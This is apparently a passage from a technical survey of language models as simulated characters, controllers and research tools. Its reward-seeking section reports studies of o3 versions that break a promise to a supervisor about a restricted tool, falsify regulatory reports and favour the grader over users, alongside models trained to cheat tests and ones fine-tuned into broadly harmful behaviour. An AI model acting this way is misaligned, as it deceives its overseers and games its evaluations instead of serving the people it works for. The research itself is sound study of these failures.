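According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to simulate many characters during next-word training, because predicting stories, speeches and arguments on web forums requires predicting what many kinds of people would say. Later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines its traits. A system prompt can make the model simulate a different character for a single conversation. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute goals to the network itself but reasonable to attribute them to the character, as readers do with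 characters in a novel.

On this account, fine-tuning on a reply should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This could explain why models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for have expressed, in unrelated conversations, a wish to harm people. Suppose that before this training, the odds that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious are 99 to 1. If a helpful assistant would write such code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, a single example changes the odds to 0.99 to 0.5, and the probability of malice rises from 1% to about 34%.

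If the user's prompt asks for insecure code, however, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the example is almost no evidence about the model's character. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same code with such a prompt, a technique known as inoculation prompting, no longer makes the model broadly harmful. This is good evidence that a prompt can do more than steer one reply, because a prompt in the training data can also affect what the model learns from the reply.

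Prompts and training also seem to act on some of the same processes inside a model. Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity in a model's network, called persona vectors, that control traits such as flattery or malice. Marks and colleagues summarise this work as showing that system prompts, examples in the input and training data can all strengthen or weaken these patterns, and that adding a pattern directly produces the corresponding behaviour. A flattering reply may therefore look much the same inside the network whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning, although fine-tuning has a longer-lasting effect.

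*Point of Order* and *Organ-Agents* gave weak evidence that fine-tuning works better than prompting, but neither tested a role like an ant's, in which the model acts on its surroundings.

### How far a role prompt moves the model

*The Assistant Axis* measured how role prompts change a model's activations. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the activations over each role's replies to give the role a position, then found the direction in which the positions differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

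The team then ran the same replies through Gemma's base model and found almost the same directions. When they pushed base models' activations towards the Assistant end, completions of "My job is to" more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. This supports the claim that later training selects from characters the model had already learned. But Marks and colleagues admit that patterns inherited from the base model may simply be easier for researchers to find than new ones.

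In two of the models, the second main direction ran from collective roles, such as swarm and hive, to individual ones, such as teenager. So these models distinguish a colony from a single character, though the experiment did not include a foraging task.

A role prompt doesn't always replace the Assistant. When researchers prompted Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant persona, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. A prompt about ants might likewise produce an assistant helping with an ant simulation instead of an ant. This could matter to a biologist because an assistant might try to make the colony succeed in conditions where real ants would fail.

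The researchers conclude that training only "loosely tethers" these models to the Assistant. They also tested a way to tighten the tether, called activation capping, which applies the rule

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

at several layers of the network. Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction towards the Assistant (with length 1), h·v measures how far the activations lie in that direction, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the rule adds 2 in the Assistant's direction. If h·v is 6, it changes nothing. Capping cut harmful answers to the character-based prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability. It might also make it harder for a model to play a convincing ghost or swarm, which these tests did not cover.

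### What could count against the account?

Some model behaviour doesn't seem to fit any plausible character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor given contradictory stage directions. They attribute other strange errors to the network's limits, just as a character in a novel may get the boiling point of water wrong because the novelist doesn't know it.

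These explanations are reasonable, but they make the account hard to refute because a critic can't easily tell a badly simulated character from no character at all. The successful predictions about fine-tuning are more convincing than the explanations of odd mistakes. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains and whether some of the model's agency could come from outside any character.

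Heavy reinforcement learning might produce behaviour that the account doesn't explain. A model trained on many graded tasks could learn to work for the grade instead of for the person asking. Even that might fit a familiar character, the student who writes whatever the examiner likes.

### Teaching a model what its grader prefers

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking and define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to observe because a grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a model that tries to satisfy the grader usually behaves like one that tries to satisfy the user.

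The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and this sometimes works. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the input indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, a late version of o3 answered 4. However, the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives two reasons not to rely on prompts. A model may not believe an implausible claim in its input, or it may recognise that it is being tested and act on what it thinks the tester wants. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

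The team therefore put the claims into the weights. They fine-tuned models on invented articles, papers and textbooks written as if the claims were true. For each comparison, they made two copies of one model. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and that another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

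grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops).

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing the two copies is necessary because reading about comprehensions might make any model write more of them. Both copies read about both styles, so the effect of reading alone should largely cancel out.

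To check the measure, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had been trained to please. The team also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tests for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the cheating less thoroughly.

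### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiment tested o3 at several points during a long run of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed relatively little.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

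| Version of o3 | Had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the leadership and the grader had opposite preferences. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, showed a similar pattern.

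The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the invented documents, so the documents that favoured finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Those that favoured honesty made it much more honest. That is still troubling, because the improvement depended on what the documents said the grader rewarded, even though they also said the leadership preferred finishing the task.

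The late version could simply have absorbed the documents better, which would widen the gap even if its underlying preference for the grader had not changed. The flat comparisons between other authorities don't exclude this, because a model that is indifferent between users and leadership will show no gap however well it has learned their preferences. But the early version had evidently learned something from the documents too, and it gave the grader's preference less weight than the late version did. Both sets of documents reduced its broken promises well below the original rate, probably because all of them drew attention to honesty.

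Reading the model's reasoning would have been a less reliable test. In separate tests, two versions of o3 discussed graders in 30 to 32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

These results show a disposition that nobody requested in a prompt and that the developers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues leave open whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. The results come from unfinished versions of one model, so they don't show how the released o3 or newer models behave.

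### Why varied training might favour the grader

Some researchers explain how such dispositions arise by looking at the training process rather than at characters. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing models by the computations that influence their actions, because training strengthens or weakens these. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning will favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. When initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line. If its slope were one, reasoning that started out ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety to dominate.

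In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, and check it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

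As a simplified example of the prediction, suppose training has 40 rounds, and each round increases the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment by 10%. A local habit, such as always running right, works in only one environment, where it starts out 20 times more common than the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Growth of a local habit | Growth of the general strategy | More common at the end |
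|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 times | 45 times | Local habit, by 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.6 times | 45 times | Local habit, by 1.1 to 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6 times | 45 times | General strategy, by 1.4 to 1 |

Every row has the same amount of training. The general strategy gains from all 40 rounds, but each habit gains only from the rounds in its own environment.

But doing what the user asked is also a general strategy, and it would grow just as fast wherever the grader rewards it. In this example, a variety of environments does not by itself favour reward-seeking over honest effort. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader makes mistakes, such as by accepting code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Better graders should therefore help even if developers keep adding environments, although they would not penalise reward-seeking when it leads to the same actions as honest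 effort.

Reinforcement learning does not always have the effect that Højmark and colleagues found. In a December 2026 course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect and did not find it. The project used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, including its training, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether variety, the quality of the graders or something else made o3 more sensitive to reward.

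## What goes wrong when a language model sits inside a control loop?

In a control loop, a language model's actions affect the readings it receives next, so a mistake may shrink or grow with each cycle.

*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated cooling system for four office zones in Tokyo. Every five minutes, the model sets seven controls: a damper (an adjustable flap) for the air to each zone, another for outdoor air, a chilled-water valve and a fan. It has to save electricity while keeping the zones between 25 and 27°C and their carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. Each step of this control loop can fail in a different way.

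| Step | In the simulated offices | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | The harness collects temperatures, carbon dioxide levels and outdoor conditions | Duct pressures and wall temperatures are missing, so two different situations can look the same |
| Text encoding | It writes the readings, the limits and the previous commands as text | The text may leave out a convention, like the compass headings missing from the birds' prompt |
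| Model reply | The model returns its reasoning and seven numbers | The numbers may be wrong, late or different from those it gave for the same text before |
| Parsing | A program checks that all seven numbers are there | The reply may be cut short or malformed, as 4.8% of one small model's replies were during fine-tuning |
| Action | The harness moves any number outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, then holds the settings for five minutes | Seven permitted settings can still add up to a stuffy office |

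A harness also needs a rule for replies it can't use. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, describes a model that chooses targets for a simulated chemical plant. If a reply fails the checks, the harness prompts the model to revise it up to twice, then repeats the last accepted target. If there is no accepted target, the run stops. Repeating an old target is usually harmless for five minutes but could be dangerous for an hour.

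Some faults come from the company that hosts the model. Rosenthal's harness requested replies without written reasoning, but the host's software did not apply the setting, so the model reasoned anyway.

### Corrections that arrive too late

The simplest mathematical description of a delayed control loop is

dx/dt = −K × x(t − τ),

where x is the gap between the system and its target, τ is the delay, and K is how strongly the controller corrects. If K is 0.5 per second, a reading 2 degrees too warm makes the controller cool the system by 1 degree per second. With no delay, the gap shrinks steadily for any positive K. With a delay, the controller is still responding to the old gap after the real one has closed, so it can overshoot. If K is too large, each swing is bigger than the last.

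At the limit of stability, a swing neither grows nor shrinks, so we can write it as x = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), which has to equal −K cos(ωt − ωτ). The two match when ωτ = π/2 and K = ω, so the delay is a quarter of a cycle and Kτ = π/2. The loop is stable only if Kτ is smaller than that. With a one-second reply, K must stay below about 1.57 per second. With 6.6 seconds, the average reply time for the simulated foraging robots, the limit falls to 0.24 per second. To avoid overshoot, Kτ must be no more than 1/e, which limits K to about 0.37 per second for a one-second reply.

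The formula assumes a controller that adjusts continuously. A typical harness takes a reading, waits for the reply, and holds that action while it waits for the next one. With one-second replies, this lowers the limit to K = 1. At K = 1, the gap measured once a second repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 indefinitely.

Letting the model reason for longer may improve its choice but also increases the delay. A controller can partly compensate for the delay by predicting what state the system will be in when its action takes effect. Shioda and colleagues tested whether models could predict how changing one control would affect the offices five minutes later. GPT-5 got three of the four tested relationships right, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b could not predict them when it had to answer directly.

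A simulation of prompted birds can run slowly and pause for the model's output, but a real building or chemical plant keeps changing while the model computes. Language models are therefore better suited to controlling processes that change over minutes than to balancing a robot.

### Errors that add up and errors that fade

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes t independent steps with probability p^t. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, and its chance falls to half after 69. At 99.9%, its chance falls to half after 693 steps, so a small gain in reliability per step makes much longer tasks possible.

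The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. When the researchers put wrong answers into a model's history, it made more mistakes at turn 100 than it did with a correct history of the same length. This also happened with larger models, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Removing the history also helped. The effect is probably the same kind of imitation that contributes to goal drift.

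Repeated sampling can keep errors from adding up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. For each move, the harness kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded very long or badly formatted replies because these were more often wrong.

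If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. For p = 99% and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, which gives the full puzzle a 34% chance of success. Increasing the lead to four raises the chance to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was already more reliable than this, and with a lead of three it finished the puzzle without an error. The experimenters supplied the strategy, so this was a test of carrying out a plan and not of finding one.

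Voting works only if the mistakes are fairly independent. If a model always gets the same 1% of positions wrong, more votes won't correct those moves, and the chance of completing 100 steps is back to 37%. In two test runs on 10,000 positions, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that was wrong both times, but one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. When they repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than independent errors would explain.

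A common formula for the number of independent votes is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent ones.

Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more in their errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

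Most control loops can recover from one wrong action. If a bad command warms an office by 1 degree and each later command halves the remaining error, the office is only 0.06 degrees too warm after four cycles. It would take a run of bad commands to overheat the office. If each command has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the probability of five bad commands in a row is one in ten billion.

But feedback may give the model nearly the same reading as before. If a reading always leads to the same mistake, and the mistake leaves the reading unchanged, the model can repeat it indefinitely. In *Can an AI keep a Single-cell Organism Alive?*, ivoras describes an informal game in which models steer a simulated amoeba towards food. They often move it back and forth until it starves. This looks like the same kind of failure, though the evidence is anecdotal, with no counts or controlled comparison.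 Feedback also cannot correct a faulty measurement, such as one from the thermostat's ageing sensor.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Before trusting a controller, engineers want to know that it will behave in use as it did in testing. Language models often give different replies to identical prompts, even at a sampling temperature of 0, where replies should not depend on chance.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits might add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1238, which rounds to 1240.

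The same prompt can produce different outputs because a server processes requests from many users together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor divides up its additions, so the scores that a user's prompt receives depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may then be different. The processor also runs thousands of calculations at once, which finish in an unpredictable order, but this is usually not the reason outputs differ. Given exactly the same batch of requests, the usual programs return exactly the same numbers.

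The laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

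Later work has tried to reduce this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of 24% to 55% in tests of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable answer can cut the output of a whole batch by 56%. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues avoid most of the slower calculations by processing each prompt alone and then filling every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. Their method was 15% to 324% faster than the earlier fix.

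Deterministic modes don't always work, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied how two popular programs batched, divided and reused their work. Three of the four deterministic set-ups gave identical scores throughout with one small Llama model, but all four gave different scores in every type of test with a small Gemma model. Qin and colleagues built an engine with a formal proof that such variations cannot change the scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons. The proof applies to a fixed model, hardware and software. The tests compared every digit of the scores, and most such differences would not change the chosen token.

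If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, it is much easier to find out why a controller failed, but the controller is no safer. The model will repeat any mistake whenever it gets the same prompt. Real sensor readings also rarely repeat exactly, so a controller that passed a test will soon receive prompts that the test didn't include.

### Five days in four offices

Shioda and colleagues compared the language models with two conventional controllers over five simulated summer weekdays. One followed rules based on an industry guideline. The other was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes in the same simulated building, using the previous year's weather.

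| Controller | Electricity compared with the rules | Time at 25–27°C | Time within the carbon dioxide limit | Highest carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline rules | – | 90.1% | 97.3% | 1,083 ppm |
| Reinforcement learning | −4.5% | 97.6% | 99.98% | 1,007 ppm |
| GPT-5 (first of three runs) | −6.9% | 97.4% | 95.0% | 1,033 ppm |
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.6% | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1,201 ppm |

GPT-5 did well for a model that had only a written description of the building, with savings between 6.8% and 7.4% across its three runs. Each run took about 600 decisions. If any mistake had ended the run, a model that was right 99% of the time would have finished only about one run in 400, so the result also illustrates how well a slow, well-measured system can tolerate mistakes.

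Part of GPT-5's electricity saving came with less fresh air. It exceeded the carbon dioxide limit more often than the rule-based controller did, though by less. The prompt may be partly responsible. In preliminary runs with only a 1,000 ppm target, GPT-5 kept the level near 900 ppm, and the team then added a separate upper limit of 1,050 ppm. The rule-based controller aimed for 950 ppm, so the comparison is partly between different targets. The reinforcement-learning controller saved electricity while bringing in more outdoor air.

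gpt-oss-20b did worse than the rules on almost everything. It made large, abrupt changes to the dampers and the fan, and its reasoning repeatedly included "Hard to know" where it needed a prediction. The team then fine-tuned it for 200 steps with reinforcement learning, scoring each proposed action by simulating the rest of the day. This brought no improvement. The score can tell a model which of its proposals was best, but it can't help much if all the proposals are poor.

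The evidence covers only one simulated building and five days, and gpt-oss-20b was run only once before fine-tuning and once after. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. A stronger test would include winter, broken sensors and late replies.

### Letting the model choose the target

If a model is slow, ordinary code can run the equipment, as in the foraging robots. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a model adjusts the settings of a PID controller, a standard formula that calculates each action from the current gap, the accumulated past gap and how fast the gap is changing. The PID controller keeps working at full speed while the model generates its reply, so a late reply does little harm. However, a bad reply can still do harm because the settings include the strength of correction, K in the delay example. With a one-second delay in the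 equipment, raising K to 2 would make the loop unstable, so a program should check for this before accepting the new value.

Rosenthal tested the arrangement in which the language model sets targets, using a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by their boiling points. The product at the top should contain 99% of the lighter liquid and the product at the bottom only 1%. Every five minutes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed targets for these two values. A model predictive controller, which uses equations to predict the effects of its actions and picks the best ones, then operated the column. The baseline was the same kind of controller with the targets fixed at 99% and 1%. The tests covered 16 combinations of feed rate and composition, with ten runs each for the language model.

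Rosenthal added up the column's deviation from the required purities over time and compared the 95th percentile of this error with and without the language model. When the column started far from the required purities, adding the model cut the error from 162 to 59. When the column started at the required purities and the feed then changed, adding the model raised the error about tenfold, from 0.38 to 3.90.

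The second result makes sense because the targets were already right and the conventional controller was good at returning the column to them, so the model could do little except make the targets worse. The first result is less secure because the conventional controller used linear equations, which fit the column poorly far from its usual state, and no test included a simple rule for moving the target in stages. When Rosenthal repeated the experiment with another model, Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs of this kind finished, so the advantage is not really confirmed beyond one model.

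In a failure specific to this design, DeepSeek-V4-Flash sometimes responded to a disturbance by proposing the column's current, disturbed state as the new target. A conventional controller acts on the gap between measurement and target, so once the two match, it does nothing to bring the column back. The column then drifts further, and the model proposes that state as the target too. In one case, the share of the lighter liquid in the bottom product was heading for 69% instead of 1%. The failure occurred in six of ten runs under one set of conditions. Adding one line to the prompt reduced that to none of ten.

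Rosenthal also tested a safety gate, an ordinary program that checks each proposal before it takes effect. The gate copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checks the result against nine limits. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate keeps the last target it accepted. In the conditions that produced the drift, this cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77.

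But the gate checks only one proposal at a time. The first steps of the drift pass because each is safe for the next half hour. Later, in one run, the gate blocked the model's attempt to return to the correct targets because such a large change would have broken another limit, so the column stayed where it had drifted. A check on the whole sequence of proposals might catch the drift sooner. *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related approach for groups of agents, in which each agent has a monitoring loop and a program modelled on immune cells looks for abnormal behaviour.

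Of the gate's 590 blocks, 534 had little to do with the language model. They arose because the required purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit, so the conventional controller broke the limit whenever it overshot by a few hundredths of a percentage point. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the required target and replaced it with the same target. Under one set of conditions, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no earlier target to fall back on. A small margin between the target and the limit would probably have prevented most of these blocks.

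The gate tested each proposal on an exact copy of the plant. In a factory, it would have only an approximate simulation, so it would let through some harmful proposals and block some good ones.

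## How reliable are language models as components of scientific work?

Besides playing living things, language models now build simulations, run them, analyse laboratory data and judge the results. If a model writes a wrong rule into an ant simulation, it can do more harm than a wrong turn by one prompted ant, because the rule affects every simulated ant and perhaps what a biologist concludes about real ones. A model can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, so each job needs its own tests.

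### Fifteen papers to turn into tissues

In October 2026, Chandratre and colleagues tested whether agents can build tissue simulations without human help. Their system, MorpheusAI, connects a language model to Morpheus, an open-source program for simulating tissues. Morpheus models are declarative, meaning they describe the tissue and leave the method of calculation to the program. A single file lists the cell types, their rules, the equations for chemical signals and the measurements to take. Software can check whether the file is correctly formatted, and a biologist can inspect the rules without reading simulation code.

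Each agent received a scientific paper and a short prompt naming the results to reproduce, and had up to four hours to write the simulation file. Ten of the 15 papers describe a simulation built with other software, and the agent had to rebuild it in Morpheus. The other five report only experiments, so the agent had to propose a mechanism itself. For each paper, the team wrote three to ten criteria, such as a particular spatial pattern or a cell speed within a certain range, and hid them from the agents. A program then reran the finished file without the agent. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the simulation met.

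| What the agent could use | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and Python, but not Morpheus | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Morpheus, Python and web search | 0.83–0.86 | 0.73 |
| Morpheus, Python and a manual, without web search | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Morpheus, Python, web search, a manual and 43 example models | 0.83–0.86 | 0.65–0.67 |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the agents that could run simulations met 83 to 86% of the criteria, and each model took under two hours and cost about $4 on average. Running Morpheus made far more difference than having the manual or the examples. For instance, an agent that runs its file can detect that two cell types fail to separate and change how strongly they stick together. Without Morpheus, the agents had no simulation results to guide corrections and stopped after about an hour. The averages don't show how much of the gap came from files that failed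 to run, which scored zero. If a third of the files had failed and the rest had scored 83%, the average would also have been 55%.

One of the ten published simulations follows the cells that become eggs and sperm in a tiny worm. It treats cells as objects that push each other around freely in three dimensions, and Morpheus can't model cells that way. The agent rebuilt the simulation on a grid, in a U-shaped gonad it designed. The cell counts were close to the published ones at every published time point the simulation reached, but it covered only about 53 of the requested 87.5 hours of the worm's life because of a one-hour limit on computing time.

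The benchmark is already a little easy for GPT-6.1 Sol, which got full marks on four of the papers in every run with Morpheus. The benchmark also covers only one simulator and one company's models.

### A language model as examiner

The scorer was itself a language model, GPT-6 Luna. It received the criteria, the file and the simulation's output, including images, and returned a verdict and evidence for each criterion. ZapGPT's image model gave a high score to cells that had not moved apart significantly when prompted to, so scores like these need to be checked against something else.

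Three of the researchers scored 225 simulations by hand, from an earlier round in which GPT-5.5 had built the models. Their scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the automated ones. Correlation doesn't detect a constant offset, but the automated scores were only 0.012 higher than the human ones on average. The two scores matched exactly in 62% of runs. The average absolute difference was 0.059 over all runs, or about 0.15 in the runs where they disagreed, which is a little less than one criterion out of five. The averages in the table are therefore probably sound, but the score of any single simulation could easily be off by one criterion.

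The human scores are also an imperfect standard. One researcher scored each run and a second looked only at doubtful cases, so we don't know how often two experts would have given a run the same score.

A line of ordinary code would have prevented some of the scorer's mistakes. One criterion required a ratio between 10 and 1,000, but the scorer passed simulations with ratios of 1,756 and 2,861. It would be better to use the language model only for criteria that need judgement, such as whether a picture shows a rosette.

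GPT-6 Luna also scored its own simulations. It gave GPT-6.1 Sol's simulations much higher scores, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, though that comparison would not reveal a shared blind spot. The scorer could also read the agent's working files, so an agent's own account of its success could influence the score. Hiding those files would make the scorer more independent.

Chance is another source of error, because Morpheus simulations include random events and the team scored each file on a single run. They chose wide numerical ranges to allow for this. They also ran one model, of cells that signal to their neighbours, with ten random seeds. The share of cells with high levels of the signal stayed between 18% and 20%, which met the criterion every time, but other models could be more sensitive to chance.

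### Two rules that make the same cluster

Even a perfect scorer can only judge what the criteria cover, and a simulation can produce the right pattern for the wrong reason. Suppose six cells lie along a strip at positions 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90. One rule is that the cells attract each other, so at each step every cell moves a tenth of the way towards their average position, which stays at 50. Another is that the cells ignore each other and move a tenth of the way towards a drop of nutrient at position 50.

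The average position of the six cells is also 50, so both rules produce the same movements. After 20 steps, each cell's distance from 50 has shrunk to 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of what it was, and the cells form a cluster. An experimenter could not tell from these positions which rule the cells follow, but could find out by removing the three cells on the right before the start.

| Cells present | Where they end up if they attract each other | Where they end up if the nutrient attracts them |
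|---|---|---|
| All six | 45.1 to 54.9 | 45.1 to 54.9 |
| The three on the left | 18.8 to 21.2 | 45.1 to 47.6 |

The criterion also has to test the cluster's location, because only the location distinguishes the two rules. Both rules would meet the criterion "The cells form a tight cluster" even after the removal, since the cluster is 2.4 units wide under either one. The average distance between cells, which Le and colleagues used to check ZapGPT's clusters, has the same limitation.

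The MorpheusAI team knew about this problem, and their prompt asked agents to keep the reported mechanisms and avoid shortcuts that reproduce a picture without them, such as placing future cells in advance. But the criteria mostly concern what the simulated tissue does. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.83 on the five papers without a published simulation and 0.86 on the others. Chandratre and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent formulated new mechanisms about as well as it rebuilt published ones. The scores support a narrower conclusion, that the new mechanisms reproduced the observations about as well. Those five papers had no published simulation to compare the mechanisms with.

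One of the five papers describes human embryos implanting in a laboratory model of the womb lining. In the agent's simulation, the embryo's outer cells stick to the lining, change type after 24 hours of contact, and then release enzymes that dissolve the tissue below. The embryo crosses the surface after the eighth day, as in the laboratory. This timing is a good check on the whole sequence but a weak check on the individual steps. If crossing takes 24 hours of contact and 24 of dissolving, a model with 12 hours of contact and 36 of dissolving would produce the same crossing time.

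In another case, the published simulation formed a rosette only if it started from a faint one, whereas the agent's version formed one from random noise. This could be an improvement, or the agent could have changed the mechanism. We can't determine which from the pattern, but a biologist can read the agent's rules in the file and compare them with alternatives.

### Success depends on the task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines work that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents, which was more varied than the fairly well-defined job of building a tissue model from a paper. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those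 that involved writing code to run and serve models. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures concern AI research, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from a quarter to three quarters lifts overall success from 30% to 50%, even if the agents don't improve. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, since a three-hour task can be easy or hard. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

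In biology, the closest equivalent is *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce 138 of the results, such as tables of gene activity. The prompts named the tools, settings and filtering rules to use. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%. On average, the models scored 36% on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 10% on larger ones. They succeeded 44% of the time on results two steps from the raw data and 24% of the time on results three or more steps away, which fits the idea that errors accumulate. But they succeeded only 30% of the time on results one step away, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

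Ordinary programs graded the results by multiplying several measures of agreement. A table that scores 0.93 for including the right genes, 0.93 for the right samples and 0.93 for the right values gets 0.80, which is just enough to pass. The pass mark was based on experts' ratings of 25 results, in which those that kept the original's biological meaning scored 0.80 on average. Unless they all scored exactly 0.80, some results that the experts accepted must have scored below the pass mark, so the best model's 48% may be a little too low.

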